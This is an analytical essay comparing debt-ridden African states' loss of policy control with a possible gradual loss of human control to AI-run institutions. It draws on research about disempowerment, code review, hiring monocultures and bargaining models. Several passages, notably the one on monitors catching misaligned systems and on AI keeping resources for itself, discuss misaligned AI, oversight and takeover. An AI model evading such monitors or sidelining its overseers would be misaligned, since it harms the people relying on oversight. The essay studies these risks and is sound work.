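Ghana sold its first large international bond in 2007, and Zambia followed in 2012. Investors did not ask for policy reforms, but they charged more interest than the World Bank and expected repayment in dollars on fixed dates. Both countries also borrowed from China. Zambia stopped paying its bondholders in November 2020, and Ghana suspended payments on most of its foreign debt in December 2022. Ethiopia missed a payment of 33 million dollars in December 2023 (Kelecha 2026, *Ethiopia's debt problem*).

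All three applied for debt relief under the G20's Common Framework, which brings China and other newer lenders into the same talks as the Paris Club. Each needed a Fund programme first. Borrowing from other lenders had given these governments more freedom for some years, but it also left them with more creditors to satisfy once they could not pay.

Zambia's restructuring took about three and a half years. The Fund approved a loan of 1.3 billion dollars in August 2022, after the creditor governments promised debt relief. In June 2023 those governments, of which China was owed the most, agreed to restructure 6.3 billion dollars of debt. Zambia then reached a deal with its bondholders, but the governments rejected it as too generous. Zambia completed a revised deal in June 2024.

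Ethiopia had similar trouble restructuring its debt. Its creditor governments rejected one agreement it had reached with bondholders, and the bondholders rejected the next proposal, according to *After Five Years in the Wilderness, Ethiopia Strikes a Debt Deal* (2026). In June 2026, Ethiopia and the bondholders agreed to replace the $1 billion bond with a new one for $880 million. The bondholders would also receive about $99 million in missed interest and a warrant, which is a right to buy part of a future Ethiopian bond.

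*Creditors Back Ethiopia's Plan to Restructure Eurobond Debt* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's creditor governments, led by France and China, accepted these terms in August but worried about the warrant. Ethiopia may settle the warrant in cash for up to 90 million dollars. Paying the full amount would give investors back three quarters of the 120 million they had given up.

By then the Ethiopian government had also changed some of the policies it had once defended. In July 2024 it let the market set the value of its currency, and the Fund approved a loan of about $3.4 billion the same day. In December 2024 parliament voted to admit foreign banks. Ethiopia's leaders had been moving towards a more open economy since 2018, so the lenders were not solely responsible for these changes. But the government made them while it was short of dollars and in default, a much weaker position than the one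 Furtado and Smith described.

Ghana has recovered furthest. On 13 July 2026 it settled the exchange of its last defaulted bonds, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Ghana nears completion of external debt restructuring* (2026). Two weeks later the Fund completed the final review of its 3-billion-dollar loan. Boechat (2026) reports that inflation was down to 5.3 per cent in June and that reserves had nearly doubled to 11.9 billion dollars by the end of 2025, enough for four months of imports. The Fund credited Ghana's reforms and favourable commodity prices. The headline in Ghana's Business & Financial Times, *Commodity surge underpins IMF programme exit* (2026), credited commodities. That should worry the government, because gold and cocoa prices have fallen before.

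Ghana stayed under the Fund's supervision by signing up for a further 36 months of reviews. NewsGhana's *IMF Completes Ghana's Bailout, Unlocks US$371 Million* describes the arrangement as "non-financing", meaning that it comes without a loan. Like Angola in 2005, Ghana presumably wants the Fund's approval to reassure other lenders. It can now leave without losing a Fund payment, though doing so might alarm investors.

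### Ending dependence without ending aid

Botswana still wanted aid long after it stopped depending on it. When Scandinavian donors prepared to leave in the 1990s because the country had become too rich, officials objected that this was unfair, and some told researchers that "you have to mismanage to benefit from development co-operation". The government could pay for its own projects but was short of skilled people, and the donors' experts left when the funding ended. Then HIV spread until more than a quarter of adults under 50 were infected. In 2000 President Festus Mogae appealed to the United Nations for help, and donors returned. Botswana accepted their help, but it did not have to change its trade policy or its budget to keep the government running.

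In 2025 many poorer countries lost aid while they still depended on it. President Trump froze most American foreign aid in January, and by March his administration had cancelled more than 80 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency. Britain, France and Germany also announced cuts. The American cuts came so suddenly that health ministries had no time to plan. Ethiopia's health ministry ended the contracts of about 5,000 health workers paid by the United States.

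Governments with some money of their own could replace part of the lost aid. Nigeria's parliament added about 200 million dollars to the health budget within weeks. Others had to close services or borrow. The cuts removed donors' influence over particular programmes, but a health minister who could not pay nurses gained no new choices.

Aid still came with conditions after the cuts. In late 2025 the United States began signing separate health agreements with African governments, starting with Kenya, which had to promise to spend more of its own money on health. Taking over the cost of its clinics could make a government less dependent on aid over time, but it could also leave less money for other services in a country that already spends a large share of its revenue on interest.

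Botswana suffered as well when diamond sales slumped. In August 2025 President Duma Boko declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicines. Whitfield and Maipose had advised countries with strong control to protect it by developing other exports, but after half a century of good management Botswana still relied on diamonds.

### What legal sovereignty was worth

None of these governments could have recovered this way if it had lost its legal standing as well as its money. Lenders still needed a government's signature, so they had to keep dealing even with governments they despised. Angola could pledge its oil to China without asking the IMF, and Botswana could refuse a donor's project.

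The right to stop paying was particularly valuable. No court can wind up a state as it can a bankrupt company, and creditors in the 2020s did not take over Ghana's customs houses the way creditors had taken over Ottoman taxes in 1881. Ghana suspended payments, which kept scarce dollars available for imports, and in 2024 the holders of about 13 billion dollars of its bonds accepted a cut of 37 per cent. Default shut these countries out of the bond market for years and led them back to the Fund, but without the right to default they would have had to keep paying, however little they had left for anything else.

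Somalia and Somaliland show how recognition helps a state get international finance. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991 and for years controlled little of the country, but other states continued to recognise Somalia. In December 2023 it completed the debt relief scheme for poor countries, which saved it about 4.5 billion dollars. Somaliland, which declared independence in 1991, has its own currency, army and elections. Israel became the first member of the United Nations to recognise it in December 2025, and Somaliland cannot borrow from the Fund or the Bank in its own name.

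Legal sovereignty also made it easier for governments to regain control. When copper or gold prices rose, the extra tax went to an existing treasury, and a newly elected government could change the law without first winning independence. Some governments were much more able to use these rights than others. In 1990 Botswana, Zambia and Mozambique all had the legal right to turn down a donor's project, but only Botswana had both the money and the planners to do so regularly.

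## How people could keep rights but lose control to AI-run institutions

Zambia could stop paying its creditors because it was still sovereign, and Botswana could turn down a donor's project. Some writers expect legal rights to protect people in much the same way if AI systems become better than people at most work.

### The case that the law would protect people

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009. He compared people in a world of far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. The locals have a reason to respect it if they use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson concluded that it matters more for machines to share our laws than to share our values.

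The argument works best if there are many AI systems with different owners and aims. Suppose a thousand AI-run companies have contracts with one another. If a court lets one of them seize a pensioner's savings, the others have to worry that the court will let a rival seize theirs. So each company would want the law to stop the others from stealing, even if it might like to steal itself. People could then keep their votes, houses and right to sue long after companies had stopped needing their work.

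History only partly supports this argument. Retirees mostly keep their savings. But settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while they took land from Indigenous peoples, so a group can uphold the law among its own members and still deny its protection to outsiders.

Even if people kept their legal rights, the value of a right would depend on the choices it gave them. A voter can choose between two parties, but the choice means less if both rely on similar AI systems to write their budgets. A customer can refuse an AI-run insurer's contract, but refusing helps only if another insurer offers different terms. Someone who loses a benefit can appeal, but an appeal works only if a person with the time, knowledge and authority to change the decision reviews it.

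### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of these choices without anyone taking away their rights. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a seizure of power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott, and partly because institutions depend on human work and cooperation. According to the paper, this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

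People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. Wages and other payments for labour account for around 60 per cent of output in the United States, and consumer spending for around 70 per cent. If an AI system can do a job more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that don't. Competition also pushes companies to let AI choose investments and suppliers, because waiting for a manager's approval takes time. Students have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers have fewer skilled people to hire and replace staff sooner.

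People might still get richer while this happened. Suppose that, of every 100 spent in an economy, people spend 70 and AI-run companies spend 30 on computers, power stations and one another's services. If people's spending grows by 5 per cent a year and the companies' by 25 per cent, after ten years people spend 114 and the companies 279. People can buy 63 per cent more than before, but their share of all spending has fallen from 70 to 29 per cent. A builder would then have much more reason to choose data centres over houses. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

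The state needs people for taxes. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might have less reason to listen to voters, although research on aid gives that idea only mixed support. The state also needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Police drawn from the same population as a crowd may refuse a ruler's order to fire on it. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means.

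Culture has depended on people too, since ideas spread only if people repeated them. An ideology that ruined its believers' communities tended to disappear along with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and answer one another's work, so an idea could spread without benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then produce a similar character in other companies' models.

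People usually expect one of these systems to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. The companies could also spend part of their profits lobbying against the tax and persuading the public to oppose it. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, if managers, ministers and customers keep choosing whatever works better at the time.

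The argument describes how people could lose control but gives little evidence about how likely that is or how fast it would happen. It is also much weaker if people remain necessary for some important work, because nurses and electricians could still strike. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection with a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. If the model is right, people could infer little about their later position from rising wages in the early years.

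### Policy myopia

Elected governments might also hand over decisions because of policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect larger risks that develop slowly. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments around 2049 that use artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

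In this account, AI systems choose which information officials and the public see, and they favour whatever attracts attention. Governments feel pressure to react quickly, and because human discussion is slow, they leave more decisions to AI. An economist whose job is to foresee a banking crisis gets moved to the latest emergency, or resigns. After enough years, the government has nobody who can tell whether an AI recommendation is bad. Representatives still vote on budgets, but the AI system has already made the real choice by deciding what to recommend. The system might also go on pursuing goals that people set in 2026 and no longer hold in 2050.

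Sahoo turns this into a model. "Capacity" means an institution's ability to challenge and change what the AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions left to AI − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that starts with a capacity of 100, leaves half its decisions to AI and never uses its own experts would fall to 100 × (1 − 0.04 − 0.09) = 87 after a year and to about 25 after ten. In the full model, it would fall faster because institutions with less capacity leave more decisions to AI. Human control in the model becomes practically impossible to restore after about 18 years. Formal procedures for challenging decisions, together with rules that reserve some attention for important problems, delay this to about 25 years.

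These numbers aren't forecasts. The decline follows largely from the equation having no term for hiring or training people, which means capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo takes the two rates from research on outsourcing, skill loss and organisational memory, none of which covered governments run with advanced AI. The sources cited for the 9 per cent rate include a psychology article, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd basis for a claim about institutional memory loss.

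The paper is more useful for its suggestions about what to watch, such as how often people challenge AI recommendations. If officials approve nearly everything, they may have lost the ability to judge it, though the recommendations may just be good. Sahoo also warns that a complaints procedure can make people more comfortable handing decisions to AI even if complaints almost never succeed.

### Would owners, loyal AI or voters keep control?

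Perhaps the best reply to this is that people would own the AI. Shareholders today know very little about their companies' daily work, but they still receive the profits and can sell their shares. Shareholders in an AI-run company could do the same. As long as AI systems own nothing themselves, everything they produce belongs to some person or to a body that acts for people. In the invented economy above, the shareholders could tell the companies to invest less and pay out more.

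Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the writer Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy owned the old sources of wealth and began the industrial revolution in a strong position, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that one group of owners can lose power to another, but it is weaker evidence that owners as a whole would lose power to their machines. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who considered the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property rights at all.

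A more serious problem for this reply is that many people own almost nothing. Ownership might keep a few million large shareholders in control and leave everyone else dependent on them or on the state. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that humanity as a whole will lose control, but people without shares could lose it much sooner, while others still had plenty.

Another reply is that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, would not let this happen, because an honest adviser would warn its users that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each system loyal is not enough. Suppose the owners of two shipping companies both have perfectly obedient AI and would both prefer to keep human dispatchers. If only one keeps them, that owner loses contracts to the other, so both replace them. Loyal AI could help the owners negotiate an agreement to keep the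 dispatchers and check that both were following it, which is an advantage over earlier technologies. But the owners would still have to want the agreement and be able to enforce it against a third company.

Voters might also get laws passed while governments still need their taxes and labour. If AI-run companies left people hungry, a candidate who promised to stop them would probably win. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but they expect limits on AI to be costly, so companies would look for ways around them and countries with strict limits might fall behind countries without them.

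This reply seems strong against absolute disempowerment, because people would notice it, but much weaker against relative disempowerment. Voters whose incomes rise every year have little reason to demand a law that would slow that growth. By the time they objected to something in particular, they might have less power to change it.

### Approving code that AI has written

Software companies are a good place to look for early signs, because AI already writes much of their code and they keep records of who approved it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect) from January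 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The typical request also grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of people reviewing requests rose by only half.

At least one person reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89, and an AI system reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19. People left a written comment on 21 per cent, down from 39. The number of requests more than tripled, partly because the company had more active developers. The table applies these percentages to every 100 requests the company used to handle.

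| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

By this rough calculation, people commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, and the number that someone approved without comment nearly tripled.

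Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and would not show whether code was becoming harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its use.

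The study is good evidence that human approval can become less thorough while the formal process stays in place, although a reviewer who approves a simple change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The study doesn't show that the company lost control. Its managers chose the target, and near the end of the period they chose to let AI approve some changes automatically. They could still bring back human review if they accepted slower work or hired more reviewers. But they might not, because a competitor that kept automatic approval would release its software sooner.

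Evidence from other developers is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is low.

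In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 89 per cent checked whether AI comments were valid when reviewing changes. Between 13 and 23 per cent let AI produce review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI reviewers because they had too many changes to read, which fits what happened at the company.

### Requiring authors to understand their papers

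Theoretical computer scientists have tried to stop a similar change in their own field. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the field's leading conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, for the 2027 meeting, describes how AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The committee feared talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

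Under the new rules, every author must be human and take responsibility for the paper. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also record a 20-to-30-minute talk explaining the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author has to appear in the recording and give the talk in person, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

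The rules may be hard to apply. The previous two meetings received about 800 submissions each, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027. If every paper had a talk of the required length, watching them all once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Members may also use AI in reviewing, provided they evaluate the work themselves.

STOC shows that an institution can notice it is losing human understanding and respond. The committee debated the rules, adopted them by a vote, and calls them experiments. Authors will not learn which papers it has accepted until February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the rules work. Even if they do, authors could understand a result without controlling the research. An author could give an excellent talk about a proof that AI found, on a question that AI suggested. A conference can also survive turning people away, whereas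 a company that insisted on the same standard might lose its customers.

### Government decisions made with AI

Governments are already using AI in decisions that people cannot easily avoid. In 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, began a trial in which AI helps decide whether certain treatments qualify for coverage before patients receive them. The agency that runs Medicare said licensed clinicians would make any final decision to refuse coverage. But it planned to pay the companies that run the reviews a share of the spending they prevented, which gives the companies a reason to prefer refusals.

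The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. Writing for the group in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) say the records show delays, denials of care and reports of harm to patients. The foundation is campaigning for stricter limits on automated decisions, so it is not neutral. Requiring approval in advance would also cause some delays and refusals even if people did all the work. The case shows that a human signature doesn't guarantee good decisions, but the AI may not have caused the bad ones.

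The Department of Veterans Affairs uses automation to process benefits claims. Its officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). But employees said that a tool meant to speed up reviews makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*). At least some staff can still recognise these mistakes, and a veteran who is refused can appeal. These are real forms of control, but they depend on employees having enough time to check the tool's work and enough experience to know when it is wrong.

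That time is already short in some agencies. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages information technology and security at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person involved in AI tasks "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contractors. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, with minimal access to the department's systems and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the customs agency, disagreed and wanted people to stay involved.

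These were two officials' opinions, and Rojas was not describing how his department decides who gets farm support or food aid. His reasoning still matches part of the gradual disempowerment argument. He said the department could no longer afford to have people check AI's work, and did not claim that AI had better judgement than his staff.

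## Where the comparison between indebted states and people holds

Finance ministries in the 1980s let lenders' economists draft their policies partly because they were short of staff, the reason Rojas gave. Such resemblances are easy to find and don't show that the later steps would follow. It is more useful to ask what each part of the process would need to work on people.

The Approximate Mind's *The New Periphery*, part of an unsigned series of essays, is one of the few works to make the comparison directly. It presents colonial trade, structural adjustment and reliance on foreign AI as three versions of one relationship. It defines a country as dependent if it needs systems that another party controls, and cannot build, own, maintain or leave them without that party's cooperation. The essay is about countries and relies more on examples than on evidence. This section goes further by extending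 the comparison to people who rely on AI-run institutions. Most of the reasoning is inferred from the history, except where a named work is credited.

### Six mechanisms

| Mechanism | Indebted states | Counterpart for people | What would have to be true of AI-run institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for outside income | Aid paid for clinics and salaries | Benefits or other payments replace most wages | They do most paid work more cheaply than people |
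| Conditions on that income | Lenders required tax rises, price rises and privatisation | Payments depend on how people behave or spend | They can set terms and check that people keep them |
| Gatekeeping | Donors and creditors waited for the Fund | A bad rating from one body leads others to refuse | They share ratings or use similar models |
| Drafting by the stronger party | Fund staff often wrote the first draft of a government's letter | AI writes the contracts, budgets and laws that people approve | Their drafts are too long or difficult for people to check |
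| Loss of skill | Donors' projects hired away ministries' accountants | People stop learning work that AI does | They work well enough that nobody pays for a human alternative |
| Elections with little to decide | New ministers inherited signed programmes | Every party's plans rely on the same AI systems | Governments cannot raise money or run services without them |

Of the six features, the need for outside income matters most, because people with a secure income of their own can turn down bad conditions. It is also the least advanced, since most working-age people still live on wages. Gatekeeping and AI drafting already exist in some places.

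The history is most detailed on the loss of skill. Donors' projects drained ministries of staff, and as donors took over more of the work, officials had less practice in making choices. Kanbur (1999), in *A Framework for Thinking Through Reduced Aid Dependence in Africa*, adds that officials also became less willing to make choices. Their weakness then became a reason for donors to take still more control. Kanbur cites a study that counted 405 aid projects in Mozambique's health ministry alone.

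An office that hands its cases to AI could enter a similar spiral, as Sahoo's model assumes. But some of the damage in Mozambique occurred because a few senior officials spent their time negotiating with donors and reporting to them. AI could take over paperwork and leave officials more time to learn. Whether they learned would probably depend on whether anyone still rewarded them for knowing the work.

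### Bargaining from a weaker position

Borrowing governments consented to their loans, and people would presumably consent to most of their dealings with AI-run institutions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) explains why consent may protect them less than it seems to. A party accepts a deal if it is better than what the party would get if the talks failed, but that fallback may be worse than what it had before it met the other side. A government that turned down the Fund in 1987 did not go back to its position in 1970, because it still had its debts and its clinics still ran on aid.

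Mohseni builds this into a model in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose people once had all 100 units to themselves, and AI makes each unit five times as productive when people use it. People now need only 20 units to be as well off as before. Suppose also that 20 units are enough to keep human workers and institutions going. An AI that cares nothing for people can then keep up to 80 units without leaving people worse off.

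If what the AI could produce without people were worth 50 units to it, it would gain by paying them their 20 for their help, because it would keep 80. If what it could produce alone were worth 90, it would do better without them, and no division would leave both sides better off than they would be apart. People could still get their 20 by threatening to impose costs on the AI, but those costs would have to exceed 10 units, or 20 if the AI needed no human help at all.

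The result depends on how much the AI could do without people. Greater capability matters mainly because it may make the AI more independent, though that link is an assumption, as Mohseni says. The model also treats humanity as one party, and an AI that wanted nothing people had could leave them alone. Given these limits, the model shows why "they will still need us" is a weak reassurance unless someone can say how much and for how long, but it doesn't predict that people will lose out.

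Even an AI that needed people might not need any particular group of them. In Mohseni's model, if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Commodity exporters had much the same problem. Chocolate makers needed cocoa, but they could buy it from Ghana or Côte d'Ivoire. Botswana's diamonds were an exception because De Beers's hold on the market protected them.

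### A household that depends on one rating

In a hypothetical future where AI-run bodies decide most questions about work, loans and medical care, a bus driver and a bookkeeper are raising two children together. They earn 2,600 a month from shifts a staffing company gives them and receive another 1,400 from an unconditional public payment. After the mortgage, health insurance, food and other necessities, they have 600 left.

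Their insurer asks them to wear monitors that record their sleep, diet and movement. They can refuse, and the insurer would charge them only 50 a month more, but it would also lower their rating, which other companies use. Their bank would then add two percentage points to the interest rate on their 180,000 mortgage, or 300 a month. The staffing company treats the rating as a sign of reliability and would cut their shifts by a fifth, which would reduce their pay by 520 a month.

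| Who acts on the lower rating | Monthly cost of refusing | Money left each month |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer only | 50 | 550 |
| Insurer and bank | 350 | 250 |
| Insurer, bank and staffing company | 870 | −270 |

The insurer makes the same demand in every row. If it acts alone, the couple can afford to keep their privacy. If all three bodies act on the rating, the couple will probably wear the monitors, although they keep every legal right, including the rights to vote, sue and appeal. A successful appeal to the insurer might not correct the bank's records, and they would have to pay the mortgage while they waited. Similarly, the Fund's own loans were small compared with the other money that depended on them.

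The bodies could exclude the same people without sharing a rating. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research suggesting that decision-makers tend to do this if they build on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model that companies adapt) or train on the same data. The bank and the staffing company could each believe that it had judged the couple independently.

Hiring provides evidence of this. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers screened applicants through one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as attention to risk and planning. A model for each job then recommended some applicants, and employers were unlikely to look further at the rest. Pymetrics kept the game results for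 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in the kinds of jobs and in what counted as success, so the shared supplier may not fully explain why the results differ.

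Some of the same study's results are reassuring. Pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models for the study, and even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. In a simulation in which people applied for a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk that all would be rejected to below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Sharing one supplier therefore made it harder, but not impossible, to find an employer willing to look further. This is less reassuring for insurance, because few families could try 25 insurers.

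Some people seem to have been almost totally excluded. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, whose job applications were repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that all the companies used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Shared screening can also help people, since a good result counts at many companies at once. The moral objection to shared screening is strongest where an easily adopted alternative would shut out fewer people, rather than just different ones.

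### How people could be worse off than governments

Borrowing governments could evade conditions because they knew more than their lenders did. The couple's insurer, by contrast, would know within hours if they took the monitors off. Capable AI could still have bad data or misread good data, but people would find it much harder to take advantage of what it didn't know.

Lenders were also under pressure to lend, partly because, as Kanbur notes, aid agencies rewarded their staff for transferring money. By contrast, an AI-run bank loses little if one family defaults and may lose nothing by turning the family away. It might compete hard for profitable customers, but that wouldn't help people with little to offer.

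States could also recover because they still had a population and a tax base when export prices rose. For a person, the equivalent is the ability to earn. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply than people, a bookkeeper who lost her job could not expect demand for her work to return, and retraining would help only if it led to another job. People as a whole would still have land, savings and public property, but many individuals have no land or savings.

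Finally, Zambians knew whom to blame, while people who depend on AI might not. The Approximate Mind argues that dependence on AI is harder to recognise because it brings benefits, such as a better harvest for a farmer in Ghana who follows an AI service's advice. If three companies refused someone a loan, a job and a medical treatment, that person might not suspect a common cause.

### How people could be better off than governments

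People start in a much better position than the borrowers did. Governments usually came to the Fund when their reserves were nearly gone, whereas people now own almost everything that AI-run institutions would need, directly or through companies and states. Voters in a democracy also elect the whole parliament that makes the law for banks and insurers, while Ghana has only a tiny share of the Bank's votes. A law that stopped insurers from passing ratings to other companies would cut the couple's cost of refusing from 870 a month to 50.

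*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for companies that AI would run and people would own. In response to the objection that such companies would speed up disempowerment, it argues that the income from automation has to go somewhere and that human owners would not want an AI to spend a company's assets on its own aims. It expects political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment, which still leaves the problem of people who own nothing unsolved.

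Developers can also train an AI system to care about its users' interests and test whether it does, whereas Zambia had no say in what the Fund's economists were trying to achieve. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares enough about people leaves them better off even when it no longer needs them. Moderate care may be enough if the AI's goals have a limit, but if they have none, the care required approaches perfection as the AI becomes more capable.

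That care also has to last. Suppose aligned systems leave 20 per cent of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems with more resources spread faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take away 30 per cent of their resources, misaligned systems lose 15 per cent on average. That is less than aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems spread. If the monitors catch 80 per cent, the average loss rises to 24 per cent and misaligned systems no longer have an advantage. Mohseni warns that detection may get worse as AI becomes more capable, and that monitors drawn from the same AI population may become misaligned too.

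People may also have more time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep progressing without a pause. If progress stalled while hospitals and power stations still needed staff, strikes would still be effective. But people's rights should not depend on a stall, because even sensible plans can fail, as a government could find after borrowing in 1978 on the assumption that copper prices would recover.

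### States are not persons

A state's control over policy is valuable mainly because of what it does for the people who live there. Kenyans gained when donors pushed President Moi into legalising opposition parties, although his government lost control as a result. Similarly, if an official demands bribes for permits, applicants may be better off if an AI system issues the permits instead, even though the official loses power. This change would count as a loss in a tally of decisions that have moved from people to AI.

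A person's control over her own life is different because it matters to her directly. Farmers gained at the factories' expense when Mozambique's government lost control of the cashew trade. If the bookkeeper loses control over who sees her medical data, other customers may get cheaper insurance, but she has still lost the choice. Loss of control is therefore in one way easier to condemn for a person than for a state, provided that the control she lost was over her own life and not someone else's.

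Some people could also keep control while others lose it, so humans could still be in charge when only a few thousand of them are. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls something AI cannot get elsewhere, such as computer chips, and stays well off until AI is nearly independent. Everyone else needs AI to be on their side much earlier, or has to hope that the small group will treat them well. Something similar happened in Africa under adjustment, when finance ministries grew stronger while other ministries lost influence.

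### Delegation and subjection

People often let others make decisions for them without losing their freedom. Airline passengers leave the flying to pilots, and many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates because they trust politicians less. If AI sets interest rates or prices insurance better than people do, using it may be similarly sensible.

This objection is right about much everyday use of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. An AI doing work that people once did is not enough. But by that standard Zambia would not count as disempowered, since it eventually recovered much of the control it had lost. The definition would also exclude a person who lost control for twenty years and then regained it, even though the loss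 would still matter to them.

A more practical test would be whether people can understand an arrangement, refuse it and reverse it without losses they cannot bear. This test is a proposal drawn from the history, but writers on debt make similar distinctions. Agou, in an essay on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, distinguishes between a government that chooses how to deal with international finance and one that must accept any terms because it has no alternative. Phenomenal World (2024) calls the Fund's early conditions intrusive but limited, predictable, temporary and reversible. A government that froze hiring under one of those programmes could hire again when the programme ended.

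Botswana's use of foreign experts passes the test because its planners understood the experts' work, the government could refuse a project, and local staff eventually took over. Zambia understood its programme and refused it in 1987, but could not afford to keep refusing. Mozambique's cashew policy could be reversed, whereas the sale of a state company usually can't be.

An independent central bank usually passes the test as well. Nobody can refuse the national interest rate, but experts outside the bank can follow its reasoning, and parliament can change the law. The test therefore has to allow decisions that individuals cannot refuse, provided people can reverse them together. If a country's loan depended on the bank's independence, changing that law would put the loan at risk, and the arrangement would be closer to subjection.

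*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three possibilities that Bales distinguishes: AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. The couple with the insurer are at least partly incapacitated, and another insurer could help them. But if every political party relied on the same AI system to write its budget, a new insurer would not help them as voters.

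The test has weaknesses. "Bearable" is vague, though a fair minimum is that people who refuse can still pay for food, housing and medical care. An arrangement can also pass the test one year and fail it a few years later, even if nobody decides to change it. The software company in He and colleagues' study could still bring back human review in 2026, but each year without it would leave fewer engineers who knew the code. Someone would therefore have to repeat the test, preferably by switching the system off for a while.

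### Safeguards from the history

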